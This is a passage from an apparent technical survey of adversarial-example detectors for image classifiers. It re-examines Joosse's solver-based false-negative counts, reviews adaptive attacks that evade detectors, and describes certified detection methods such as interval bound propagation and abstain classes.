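The baseline follows from the results if the solver's answers are right. Whether a box contains a misclassified input does not depend on the detector. Two detectors had close false negatives for all 200 images, so all 200 boxes must contain a misclassified input. The classifier gets 4.3% of unaltered test images wrong, so it probably misclassifies about nine of the 200 images before any change. For the other 191 or so, a change of at most 0.002 per pixel would have to be enough to make the classifier wrong.

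That would make this classifier far more fragile than similar ones. Carlini and colleagues tested a small MNIST network with 97% accuracy. In the searches that finished, the nearest input with a chosen wrong label was at an average distance of 0.038. The nearest input with any wrong label is closer than this average, but Joosse's limit is 19 times smaller than 0.038.

Bosman and colleagues provide a closer comparison, since they proved a safe distance around each image. One of their classifiers is similar in size and accuracy to Joosse's, with about 42,000 parameters and 96.2% of test images correct. For the 98 correctly classified test images they examined, the smallest proved safe distance was 0.005 and the average was 0.052, so none had an error within 0.002. The same was true of ten of the 12 ordinary MNIST classifiers they examined. Even their least accurate classifier, at 75.7%, had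 an average safe distance of 0.027.

A third comparison uses a network with two hidden layers of 24 neurons. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels*, checked it on the first 100 MNIST test images using the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They proved that for 96 of the images, changing each pixel by at most 1 could not cause a misclassification. The unit must be one grey level out of 255, or about 0.004, because a change of 1 on the scale from black to white would allow any image. One of the other four images was misclassified before any change, so only three of 99 correctly classified images had an error within a distance twice as large as Joosse's. At 11 grey levels, or about 0.043, the number of images without an error fell to 19.

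All these classifiers learned from standard MNIST images, while Joosse's learned from noisy ones, so they are not exact substitutes. However, the noise makes a baseline of 200 harder to explain, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that near an image, the correct digit's lead over a wrong digit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, with weights w₁ to w₇₈₄. A change of at most 0.002 per pixel can reduce the lead by at most

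0.002 × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₇₈₄|)

The random noise also moves the lead up and down. Noise spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 has a standard deviation of 0.2/√12, or about 0.058, so the lead has a standard deviation of

0.058 × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₇₈₄²)

A sum of 784 absolute values is at most √784 = 28 times the square root of the sum of their squares. The small change can therefore reduce the lead by at most 0.002 × 28 = 0.056 times that square root. That maximum is slightly less than one standard deviation of the noise.

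If every image were this close to an error, the noise alone should cause many mistakes. For a single wrong digit, a bell curve puts at most about 38% of its values within any range one standard deviation wide, so at most about 38% of noisy versions of a digit could be on the right side of the boundary but within reach of a 0.002 change. With nine wrong digits the share could be higher, perhaps 60%. But the classifier gets 95.7% of the noisy test images right, and a baseline of 200 would require nearly all of those to be within reach. The calculation doesn't prove the count is wrong, because noise can switch ReLUs on or off and the real classifier therefore isn't a simple weighted sum, but it does mean the count needs an explanation.

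### An odd count for one detector

Of the 10,000 unaltered test images, the SVM that takes the classifier's scores as input flags 3,831 that the classifier labels correctly. Each of these is already a false positive at distance zero, so the solver should count it. In a random sample of 200 images, the solver should therefore find close false positives for at least 77 or so. It found them for only 38, a gap that random sampling would almost never produce.

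The count of close false negatives is also higher than expected. This SVM should pass about 120 unaltered images, but 175 have a close false negative. Both differences would make sense if the version of the detector in the query flagged fewer inputs than the version Joosse tested. One possible clue is that the thesis's formula for this query uses the classifier's outputs after ReLU, although the output layer has no ReLU. If the program did the same, every negative score would have reached the SVM as zero. This may be only a notation error, since the formula for the neural network detectors uses the correct values.

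### What would settle it

The most direct check is to run every image that Marabou returned through the original classifier and detector. A real false negative must get a wrong label from the classifier and "normal" from the detector. Joosse shows one example, an altered 6 that the classifier labels as a 7 at a distance of exactly 0.002 and that passes the 2x32 detector on the hidden layer. The thesis doesn't report running this check on the full set, though it would take only seconds.

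The baseline can be computed by removing the detector from the false negative query and checking whether each of the same 200 boxes contains a misclassified input. These queries are smaller than the ones Marabou has already solved. An attack such as PGD at 0.002 would quickly give a lower estimate of how many boxes contain one. For the SVM that takes the scores as input, it would help to fix the pixels at an unaltered image's values and compare the solver's scores with those of the original program.

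If the returned images are real and the baseline is 200, Joosse's counts are correct and the classifier is exceptionally fragile. Someone would then need to repeat the experiment on a more robust classifier before drawing conclusions about detectors in general. If the baseline is much lower, some of the reported false negatives cannot be real, and the error could be in the query, the program or the solver. The published results don't show which of these possibilities is true.

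In either case, future experiments could report the baseline next to the count of close false negatives. Two detectors can both have a count of 50, but one that misses errors near 50 of 60 vulnerable images is nearly useless, while one that misses them near 50 of 200 catches many. It would also help to list a detector that never flags anything, for comparison.

### Limits and later work

Joosse acknowledges that the experiment covers only one data set of small images, one small classifier, one training attack and one distance limit. The detectors are simpler than the published designs they resemble, and the neural networks lack the training that Metzen and colleagues used to harden detectors against attackers who know about them. In the original work, an attacker who could see an ordinary detector reduced its accuracy nearly to chance while also pushing the classifier's accuracy below 30%,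 but the hardened detector stayed above 70% accuracy under the same kind of attack. A solver could test whether hardening also reduces close false negatives, or only makes them harder for gradient-based attacks to find.

The thesis also warns that a close false negative doesn't make a system easy to attack. The attacker still has to find the right image, which may be difficult without access to the network or enough computing power.

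For follow-up work, Joosse proposes training detectors on several stronger attacks, trying other distance measures and the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet datasets, and doing a case study in a real application. In 2021, larger queries looked likely to time out, so Joosse suggested searching only the most important pixels or renting more computing power. Searching fewer pixels could still find real errors, but it could not prove that a box contains none. Today's faster verifiers make a full search of somewhat larger networks more realistic.

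Nobody appears to have published a replication. The simplest one would use the same design with several classifiers, trained from different random starting weights, and repeat the searches at limits from 0.002 to 0.1. At 0.1, the boxes would include the FGSM images used to train the detectors, so the results would show whether the most accurate detectors also miss errors at the distance they were built for.

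## Testing detectors with attacks

Joosse's test set came from a fixed attack, FGSM, which altered the images to fool the classifier without taking the detector into account. An adaptive attack searches for an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector passes. The false negative query states the same two conditions, but an attack usually follows gradients from one image to the next, while a solver reasons about the whole box.

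### Ten detectors re-examined

By 2017, researchers had published several detectors with good results against fixed attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of them, from seven papers, against three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know a detector exists. The second knows everything about the detector, including its weights. The third knows the design but not the weights, and has to train a copy and hope that images that fool the copy also fool the original.

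Carlini and Wagner used their own attack, which looks for the image nearest the original, by Euclidean distance, that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class. It nearly always succeeds if it may change the image enough, so a useful detector should force it to change the image much more. The table gives results for six of the ten detectors, on MNIST unless stated otherwise.

| What the detector relies on | Simple or original attacks | Stronger attack that ignores the detector | Adaptive attack |
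|---|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Catches nearly 100% | Catches 98.5% | Always succeeds, distance 10% larger |
| A separate network that reads the image | Catches nearly 100% | Catches 98% | Always succeeds, distance about 10% larger |
| A side branch on a hidden layer (CIFAR-10) | Catches 99% | Catches 81%, with 28% false positives | Evades it, distance 34% larger |
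| Hidden-layer statistics and support vector machines | First stage catches 80%, no false positives (ImageNet) | First stage catches 62%, with 37% false positives | Not needed |
| Agreement between randomised runs | Catches 96%, under 1% false positives | Catches 75% | Succeeds 98% of the time, distance 80% larger |
| The classifier's answer after blurring | Blurring removes the errors | Blurring removes 80% of the errors | Distance no larger |

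Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker knew nothing about the detectors. Against an attacker who knew everything about them, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

Metzen and colleagues designed the side branch. Carlini and Wagner trained it on ordinary attacked images, without the hardening described earlier. The adaptive attack had to distort images 34% more than it did without a detector, but people still couldn't see the changes.

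Another detector looked for unusual patterns in an image's principal components, the combinations of pixels that account for most of the variation in a data set. It separated attacked images from normal ones on MNIST, but only because the border pixels of a normal digit are almost always black and most attacks brighten them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. Joosse's added noise was a sensible precaution against this flaw.

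A detector based on density estimates also worked less well on photographs than on digits. On CIFAR-10, it scored the nearest adversarial example as more typical than the original image 80% of the time. On MNIST, it was one of the better designs and raised the adaptive attack's average distance from 2.05 to 3.81, a level at which people begin to notice the changes.

The choice of baseline can also make a defence look better than it is. One defence gave the classifier only the first 25 principal components of each image, which made it nearly three times as hard to fool as the same network given all 784. But an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was harder to fool than either.

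The most instructive case is the detector that runs a network many times with random parts switched off and flags an image if the answers vary. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, and a tester who stopped there would have reported that it was fairly robust. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the way they had combined the classifier and detector into one function, which gave the attack poor gradients. Their revised attack looked for images that fooled many random versions of the network at once, and it succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes to the images had to be about five times larger than without the detector, but they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

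An attacker can fool a detector without having its weights. Attacks developed on a copy of the classifier with an extra "adversarial" class succeeded against the original 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those used against an undefended classifier.

Carlini and Wagner recommend that designers test a detector against strong iterative attacks and on more than MNIST, show that adaptive attacks fail against it, and report how many attacks it catches at a false positive rate of 1%. Joosse's conventional test, which used only FGSM on MNIST, would not have met this standard. The solver search partly makes up for the missing adaptive test, but only within a distance of 0.002 from each image.

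### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Adaptive tests are now common in papers on detectors. *GraphRectify* uses only adaptive tests in its final evaluation, attacking each detector in four ways. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* adds an adaptive test to its tests on fixed attacks. *USAD* (2026) gives the attacker full access to the classifier and the detector. In *GeoDetect* (2026), the detector compares each image with a batch of reference images. In one test, the attacker knows the method but must use a different batch.

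Other evaluations vary the data or the attack method. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes three settings, in which the test images come from the same data set, a different data set or a different attack. These settings test whether a detector generalizes, but none of them requires an attacker who is trying to evade the detector.

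The gap between the two kinds of test is still very large. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked four standard detectors on three collections of small photographs, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 (about 0.03). Two of the detectors use the classifier's scores, and two use its internal values. Between 97% and 100% of the images that fooled the classifier also passed the detector. When the attack targeted a detector that checks the classifier's confidence on CIFAR-10, the altered images looked less suspicious than normal ones in about 97% of comparisons.

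Their own detector is a second network that starts as a copy of the classifier. It flags an image when it assigns low probability to the classifier's answer. They trained it on adaptive attacks, which target both networks at once, and set its thresholds to flag about 5% of normal images. Between 51% and 58% of successful L-infinity attacks got past it. This is a real improvement, and nearly all of it came from training on adaptive attacks. Without them, the share of attacks that got past the detector on CIFAR-10 rose from 54% to almost 100%.

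The protection didn't extend reliably to other kinds of change. Under a limit on Euclidean distance, about 95% of successful attacks got past the new detector on two of the data sets, and 38% did on the third. Each attack targeted one chosen wrong class, while the false negative query accepts any wrong class, so the share of images with an undetected error nearby is probably higher than these figures suggest.

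*Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025) reports more mixed results. Its detector uses small networks trained to imitate the classifier's internal values on normal images, and flags an image when the imitation is poor. Rojas compared it with up to three earlier detectors, using an adaptive version of PGD with a limit of 0.1 and allowing 10% false positives.

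- On MNIST, the attack failed against every detector.
- On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it succeeded about 20% of the time against the new detector and nearly always against the others.
- On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it got past every detector most of the time.

The attack took only 20 steps and had no random restarts, and Rojas acknowledges that a longer search might succeed more often. These limits may partly explain the clean result on MNIST. When the attacker ignored the detectors, one of the four did no better than guessing on changes of up to 16/255 and was well short of perfect at 32/255, so it is surprising that an adaptive attack with a limit of 0.1 (about 26/255) never got past it.

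Designing a good adaptive attack has usually required an expert to study each detector. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work. They count more than thirty published defences, including detectors, that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Their best agent broke 21% of the defences taken from real research code. In a later version of the paper from the same year, a group of agents broke 37% of these defences and 87% of simplified ones written as exercises. Newer models would probably do better.

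### How close attacks come to the exact answer

On a small network, a solver can measure how much farther an attack's adversarial example is from the original image than the closest possible one. Carlini and colleagues did this in the study described earlier, using an MNIST classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons and ten images, each with the nine wrong digits as targets. Each search started with an example from the Carlini–Wagner attack and used Reluplex in a binary search for a closer one. In the 38 of 90 L-infinity searches that finished, the average distance was 0.042 for the attack and 0.038 for the proved minimum.

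The attack was therefore close on average, but in many cases the true nearest example was 30% or 40% closer. Gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, a point that no small step improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. Restarting from random nearby points did not help much. A small step toward the solver's answer did help, but an attacker without a solver wouldn't know the direction.

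The 38 finished searches were also unrepresentative. The attack's average distance over all 90 cases was 0.063, so the solver had finished mainly in cases where the errors were close.

Carlini and colleagues used the same method to test adversarial training, a defence that repeatedly attacks a classifier and trains it to label the attacked images correctly. Reluplex finished 35 of the cases for both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network. In these, the average proved distance to the nearest error rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a 4.2-fold increase. The distances found by the attack rose by a similar factor, and the proofs rule out that, in these 35 cases, they rose only because the training had made the attack work badly. In seven of the cases, however, the nearest error moved closer, by about 13% on average.

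Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, made a much larger comparison. They trained nine small networks on MNIST and nine on CIFAR-10, each with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and used more than 2,200 images from each data set. For every image they kept the closest error found by any of seven attacks, one of which added only random noise. They then computed the exact L-infinity distance with the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues.

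The attacks overestimated the distance by 2.04% to 4.65% on average, depending on the data set and the attack settings. For about 98% of the CIFAR-10 images and 80% of the MNIST images, the difference was smaller than one grey level in an 8-bit file. These figures exclude the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases where the verifier did not find an exact distance. The faster attack settings took about eight hours on one desktop computer. The slower settings and the exact searches together took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

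An attack that only slightly overestimates the distance to the nearest error can still miss many vulnerable images when the tester uses a fixed limit. Suppose the nearest error is 0.099 away and the attack finds one 3% farther out, at about 0.102. With a limit of 0.1, the attack fails and the tester records the image as safe. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to miss an error when the nearest one was close to the limit.

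They compared PGD with an exact search on four MNIST classifiers of the same design, each trained to withstand changes up to a different limit. The verifier reached a definite result for all 10,000 test images. The last column, calculated from their figures, excludes images that the classifier got wrong before any change.

| Distance limit | Wrong before any change | PGD finds an error | Exact search finds an error | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
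|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

Attacks look much worse in these results than in those of Marro and Lombardi, but Tjeng and colleagues counted the images that a single attack missed, while Marro and Lombardi measured distances using the best of seven attacks. The training methods also differed, and some may leave a network with gradients that are harder to follow.

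One undetected adversarial example disproves the claim that a detector catches every error near a given image. An attack can find such an example with little compute, even for a full-size network, but no number of failed attacks proves the claim. A solver can either find an example or prove that none exists, though only for models small enough for the search to finish. A tester can combine the two methods by running attacks first and using the solver only on the images where they fail.

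### When the gradients mislead

None of these three comparisons included a detector. Attacks may miss more errors when one is present, because an input must both be misclassified and pass the detector, and the inputs that do both may form a narrow strip.

The two-input example shows the difficulty. The classifier is wrong when h is above 0.1, and the detector flags the input when h is above 0.15. The normal input has an h of 0.05, and a distance limit of 0.06 allows h to range from 0 to 0.17. A simple adaptive attack combines its two aims into one score, the wrong class's lead minus λ times the detector's score, and tries to make it as large as possible:

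(h − 0.1) − λ(h − 0.15)

If λ is 0.5, the score rises with h, so the attack ends at 0.17, where the detector flags the input. If λ is 2, the score falls as h rises, so the attack ends at 0, where the classifier is right. If λ is 1, the score is 0.05 everywhere, so the attack has no gradient to follow. No choice of λ makes the attack end between 0.1 and 0.15, where the false negatives are. With λ below 1, an attack that checks the image after each small step could notice a false negative as h rises, but an attack that checks only its final image would miss it.

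The attack in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) avoids the combined score by working on one aim at a time. In the example, such an attack would raise h while the classifier is right and lower h while the detector flags the input, which leads into the strip if the steps are small enough. When tested on four leading detectors, the attack reduced the classifiers' accuracy to 0%, and the detectors caught none of the attacked images.

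A solver doesn't need to balance the two aims, because it treats h > 0.1 and h ≤ 0.15 as separate constraints that must both hold. Flat gradients, such as those from SafetyNet's thresholds, don't stop it either.

Testers can check for misleading gradients. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which presents a detector that compares a network's layers, calculates the attack's direction using smoother approximations of the steps that block gradients. It also runs an attack that uses no gradients. If such an attack finds errors that the gradient-based one missed, the gradients were probably misleading. If it finds none, the detector may be robust, or both attacks may be too weak.

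Marro and Lombardi warn that the close agreement they found may not hold for other defended models. Joosse's nine detectors would be a good test of this. A researcher could run an adaptive attack at a limit of 0.002 on the same 200 images and count how many of the solver's close false negatives it also finds. Some of the solver's counts are in doubt, so the comparison should include only images that fool the original classifier and pass the original detector.

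## Detectors that carry a proof

In the work described so far, researchers built a detector first and looked for its mistakes afterwards. A detector can also be designed so that a proof comes with it. One way is to run a verifier on each input as it arrives, and flag the input unless the verifier proves that the classifier gives the same label to all nearby inputs. Another is to give the classifier an extra output for declining to answer, and train it so that it is easy to verify.

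### Checking each input as it arrives

Suppose an attacker changes a normal image x by at most ε per pixel to produce x′, and the classifier labels x correctly but x′ incorrectly. The box of all images within ε per pixel of x′ then contains x, which the classifier labels differently from x′. A detector that flags every input whose box contains more than one label will therefore catch x′, without needing the original image, the correct label or the attack method.

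Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, built a detector on this principle. For each input, their method tries to prove that the label is the same everywhere in the box. It replaces every undecided ReLU with the looser linear constraints described earlier and never splits into cases. These constraints define a convex outer bound, a region with flat sides that contains every set of scores the network can produce from the box. The method calculates how small the predicted class's lead over each other class could become in that region. The detector passes the input if every lead stays positive and flags it otherwise.

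Finding the smallest lead exactly would require solving a large linear optimisation problem for each rival class. Wong and Kolter instead use the dual problem, in which every valid solution gives a guaranteed lower limit on the lead. They show that the dual has nearly the same form as the network run backwards, so once the neurons' ranges are known, a single backward pass gives a usable limit.

The outer bound is never too small, so the detector catches every adversarial example within the limit. It also raises some false alarms, because the bound may be too large. On MNIST with a limit of 0.1, a network trained for the purpose misclassified 1.80% of the unaltered test images, and the method failed to certify the correct label for 5.82%. The difference, 4.02%, is the share of images that the classifier gets right but the detector flags. This share is much higher on harder data.

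| Data | Distance limit | Classifier wrong | Classifier right, detector flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 1.80% | 4.02% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 0.1 | 21.73% | 12.80% |
| Human activity, from smartphone sensors | 0.05 | 7.80% | 14.10% |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.01 | 20.38% | 20.29% |

Even these rates require special training, which minimises the worst error in the outer bound instead of the error on the image. Training this way on MNIST took about five hours on one graphics processor and 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. An ordinarily trained MNIST network misclassified 1.07% of the images, but the method could not certify any image, so the detector would flag every one that this network classifies correctly.

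In the two-input example, the classifier is wrong when x₁ − x₂ is above 0.1, and changing x₁ and x₂ by up to ε each can move that difference by up to 2ε. When ε is 0.03, the check flags every input whose difference lies between 0.04 and 0.16. This includes (0.53, 0.42), which the original detector missed, but also the normal input, whose difference is 0.05. When ε is 0.02, the check flags differences between 0.06 and 0.14 and passes the normal input.

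An attacker who can make larger changes can get past the check. If the difference is 0.2, the classifier gives the same wrong label everywhere within 0.03 of the input, so the check passes it. The guarantee also assumes that the classifier labels the original image correctly. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of certified networks, points out, a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

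Joosse's classifier would be a very poor candidate for such a check. If the solver's counts are right, the check would flag all 200 images that the classifier gets right, even with a limit of 0.002. It would miss no attacks on those images, but the system would be useless.

### Exact and heuristic searches

Marro and Lombardi propose a similar defence called Counter-Attack, which runs its own attack on each incoming input. If the attack finds an input within ε that gets a different label, Counter-Attack flags the original. The guarantee depends on the search method.

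| Search method | If the detector passes the input | If the detector flags the input |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search | The label is constant in the box | The label changes in the box |
| Heuristic attack, such as PGD | The label may still change | The label changes in the box |
| Guaranteed lower limit, as in Wong and Kolter's method | The label is constant in the box | The label may still be constant |

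A detector that uses a heuristic attack therefore loses the guarantee that matters most for security, because the attack may fail to find the original image's label, and the detector would then let an adversarial example through. Marro and Lombardi describe this version as having no false positives, meaning that the label does change near every flagged input. Like a detector that uses an exact search, it still flags normal images close to a decision boundary, even if the classifier labels them correctly.

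Exact searches are slow. Marro and Lombardi's experiments on exact distances, described earlier, took roughly one processor-core hour for each combination of image and network, even though the networks were small. Counter-Attack only has to check whether the distance is below one limit, which is usually much easier than computing it exactly. It could also save time by running the exact search only on inputs that neither a quick lower bound nor a quick attack can settle.

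A defender who lacks the computing time for exact searches could correct for the attack's errors. Marro and Lombardi found that a straight line fitted to the attacks' distances predicted the exact distances with an average R² of at least 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit). If attacks typically overestimate the distance by 4%, the detector could flag inputs whose nearest known error is up to 4% beyond the limit. However, the fit was measured on ordinary test images. An attacker could look for unusual inputs on which the defender's attack does badly, and the correction offers no guarantee for those.

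An exact check on the L-infinity distance also covers Euclidean and L1 attacks with the same numerical limit. An attacker who makes a larger change can evade the exact check only by finding a misclassified input for which the entire box around it has the same wrong label. Marro and Lombardi prove that finding such an input is harder in the worst case than running the check, but they expect it to be easy when the attacker's limit is much larger than the defender's.

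### Faster checks

Some newer methods avoid most of the run-time computation with a Lipschitz bound, a guaranteed limit on how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes. Suppose that no score can change by more than ε when the input moves a distance of ε. A top class that leads by more than 2ε then stays on top after any such move. With ε at 0.1, the detector would pass an input whose top class leads by 0.25 and flag one whose top class leads by 0.15. The detector needs only the scores the classifier has already computed.

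Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, compute the Lipschitz bounds in advance and certify each output as it appears. After finding that an earlier certifier sometimes approved unstable outputs, they wrote theirs in Dafny, a programming language that lets developers prove a program correct.

Gaining speed often means accepting a high rate of false alarms. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) applies such a rule to a network whose design fixes the bound exactly. The detector provably rejects every successful Euclidean attack within its limit, but its false positive rate in one test was 31.5%, though the methods it was compared with had higher rates. Versions for ordinary networks estimate the bound near each input, and their guarantee holds only where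 the estimate meets a further condition.

Other methods weaken the guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) argues that a full certificate for every input is wasteful when most inputs are clean. Its alternative runs the model only once for the certification step, but it limits the failure rate across test inputs as a whole and guarantees nothing about a particular input. This is useful to an operator who cares about average reliability, but less useful against an attacker, who can choose inputs that are far from average.

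*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) also gives a probabilistic guarantee. For an adversarial example made from a training image, with probability at least 1 − τ, where the user chooses τ, either the classifier abstains or the change was larger than a calculated minimum. Small changes therefore rarely fool the classifier, but the guarantee depends on assumptions about the data and on a limit on how fast the classifier's internal values can change.

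### Iceman: finding the errors in advance

*Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2024) presents Iceman, a system that does the slow verification before deployment. Iceman protects software that monitors network traffic for attacks. The software classifies traffic with a tree ensemble, a set of decision trees whose outputs it combines. Each tree checks a series of conditions, such as whether a connection lasted longer than some threshold, so the ensemble divides all possible inputs into boxes and gives every input in a box the same output. An attacker may be able to move malicious traffic into a "benign" box by slightly changing the connection's duration or number of packets.

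Iceman uses VoTE, a verifier for tree ensembles. VoTE takes the region around a known sample, computes which outputs the ensemble could produce there, and splits the region wherever more than one is possible. It normally stops at the first part where the output is wrong. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani changed VoTE to continue and record every such part, called a counterexample region. Recording these regions took 33 to 155 minutes for each of four data sets, two of network traffic and two of messages sent inside cars.

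Iceman compares each feature of new traffic with the recorded regions, gives more weight to the features that matter most to the ensemble, and applies a threshold to the total. In tests on a mix of altered and unaltered samples, it labelled 98% to 100% correctly. It was also 5 to 115 times faster than OC-Score, a detector that compares each input with a large set of reference samples.

VoTE proves that every input in a counterexample region is misclassified, but Iceman's own decisions are not proofs. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani chose the threshold by experiment, and the regions cover only the surroundings of known samples. The system also stores the range of each feature separately. If one region has short connections with few packets and another has long connections with many packets, a short connection with many packets matches a stored range on both features, although it lies in neither region.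 On one data set, Iceman missed about 1% of attacks. The altered samples were designed to fool the tree ensemble, not Iceman, so an adaptive attack might do better.

### Interval bound propagation

Run-time checks work well only if the classifier's label is stable around most normal inputs, and certified training aims to produce such classifiers. A popular method is interval bound propagation. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues developed it into a practical way to train large networks. It is the simplest form of bound propagation. It gives every value in a layer a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and computes the next layer's limits from these alone.

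Let m = (l + u) / 2 be the middle of each range and r = (u − l) / 2 half its width. For a layer with weights W and biases b, the new middle and half-width are

m′ = Wm + b

r′ = |W|r

where |W| is the table of weights without their minus signs. The limits after ReLU are ReLU(m′ − r′) and ReLU(m′ + r′).

For example, suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −3 and no bias. Its inputs are 0.5 and 0.2, and each can change by up to 0.1.

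- The middle is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4.
- The half-width is 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5.
- The value before ReLU lies between −0.1 and 0.9.
- The value after ReLU lies between 0 and 0.9.

These limits are exact for a single neuron but become loose in later layers. Calculating them takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so a program can repeat the calculation at every training step.

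At the last layer, the method assumes the worst. It gives the right class its lower limit and every other class its upper limit. If the right class still wins, the image is certified. Gowal and colleagues train on a mixture of the usual error and the error on these worst-case scores:

L = κ · ℓ(scores, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(worst-case scores, y)

Here ℓ is the loss for the correct label y, and κ sets the balance. Training starts with κ at 1 and ε at 0, then gradually lowers κ to ½ and raises ε to its target. The simple limits are fairly tight for a network trained this way, although they are often useless for an ordinary network.

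Gowal and colleagues certified 97.8% of MNIST test images at a perturbation limit of 0.1, 92.0% at 0.3, and 32.0% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255. They used the exact method of Tjeng and colleagues for the final count, with a time limit for each image. Their largest model for these data sets had 17 million parameters.

### Adding an abstain class

In *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) extended this training to a classifier with an abstain class. The network has one output for each class and one extra, and it does not label the image if the extra output scores highest. The classifier and detector are therefore a single network, trained together.

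An image with the right label y is certified if, for every allowed change and every wrong class k,

s_y ≥ s_k or s_a ≥ s_k

where s_a is the score of the abstain class. Every altered image then gets either the right label or no label. Ties aside, this is the false negative query turned around. A solver would look for an image in the box on which some wrong class beats both the right class and the abstain class, and the image is certified if there is none.

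The right class may win in one part of the box and the abstain class in another, so, as with the detector queries discussed earlier, it isn't enough to bound each lead separately. The method instead looks for a weight η between 0 and 1 that keeps

η(s_y − s_k) + (1 − η)(s_a − s_k)

above zero throughout the box. At least one of the two leads must then be positive at every point.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) uses several abstain classes and illustrates the benefit with inputs that are single numbers. Normal inputs cluster around 0, and adversarial ones around 10 and −10. A classifier with no hidden layer and one abstain class can set only one cut-off, so it misses the attacks on one side and gets about 34% of inputs wrong. With two abstain classes, it can set a cut-off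 on each side, and the error falls below 10%.

An extra layer could merge several abstain classes into one, but interval limits get looser with every layer, so fewer images would be certified. Several abstain classes can also end up catching the same images, which is why a small network with ten abstain classes did worse on CIFAR-10 than one with a single abstain class. Baharlouei and colleagues fixed this by penalizing unused abstain classes during training.

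They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 using larger networks. They reported their multi-abstain results with both interval bounds and β-CROWN, a tighter verifier that uses branch and bound.

| Distance limit | Method | Correct on unaltered images | Certified right or abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | No abstain class | 49.5% | 31.6% |
| 8/255 | One abstain class | 44.4% | 36.4% |
| 8/255 | Several, interval bounds | 43.3% | 38.6% |
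| 8/255 | Several, β-CROWN | 43.3% | 42.5% |
| 16/255 | No abstain class | 31.0% | 21.9% |
| 16/255 | One abstain class | 33.6% | 32.1% |
| 16/255 | Several, interval bounds | 33.8% | 35.4% |
| 16/255 | Several, β-CROWN | 33.8% | 37.2% |

Abstaining counts as a success in the certified column but as a mistake in the column for unaltered images, which is why the certified figures are higher in the last two rows. The box around an image includes the image itself, so if an image is certified but the network doesn't label it correctly, the network must be abstaining on it. At 16/255, this happens for at least 3.4% of the unaltered test images. A network that always abstained would be certified on every image and correct on none, so the certified figure means little without the accuracy on unaltered images.

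On MNIST, Baharlouei and colleagues report that PGD attacks with a limit of 0.4 succeeded on 3.9% of images when the network had several abstain classes, 4.2% when it had one and 6.7% when it had none. But the network with several abstain classes failed to label 5.0% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 2.3% for the network with none.

Certified training without an abstain class has also improved. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) combines interval bounds with guidance from a second network trained on attacked images. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the resulting network was correct on 53.7% of unaltered images and certified on 35.8%. The certified figure is lower than the 42.5% above, but here every certified image keeps its correct label.

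### Training for a proof or asking a solver afterwards

Joosse's method works on any detector that a solver can encode, however it was trained, and gives an exact answer if the search finishes. Interval bounds may fail to prove a property that is true. In the table above, β-CROWN certified 3.9% more of the test images than interval bounds did at 8/255, on the same network. A researcher can therefore train with interval bounds, which take less compute, and use a more exact verifier for the final count of certified images.

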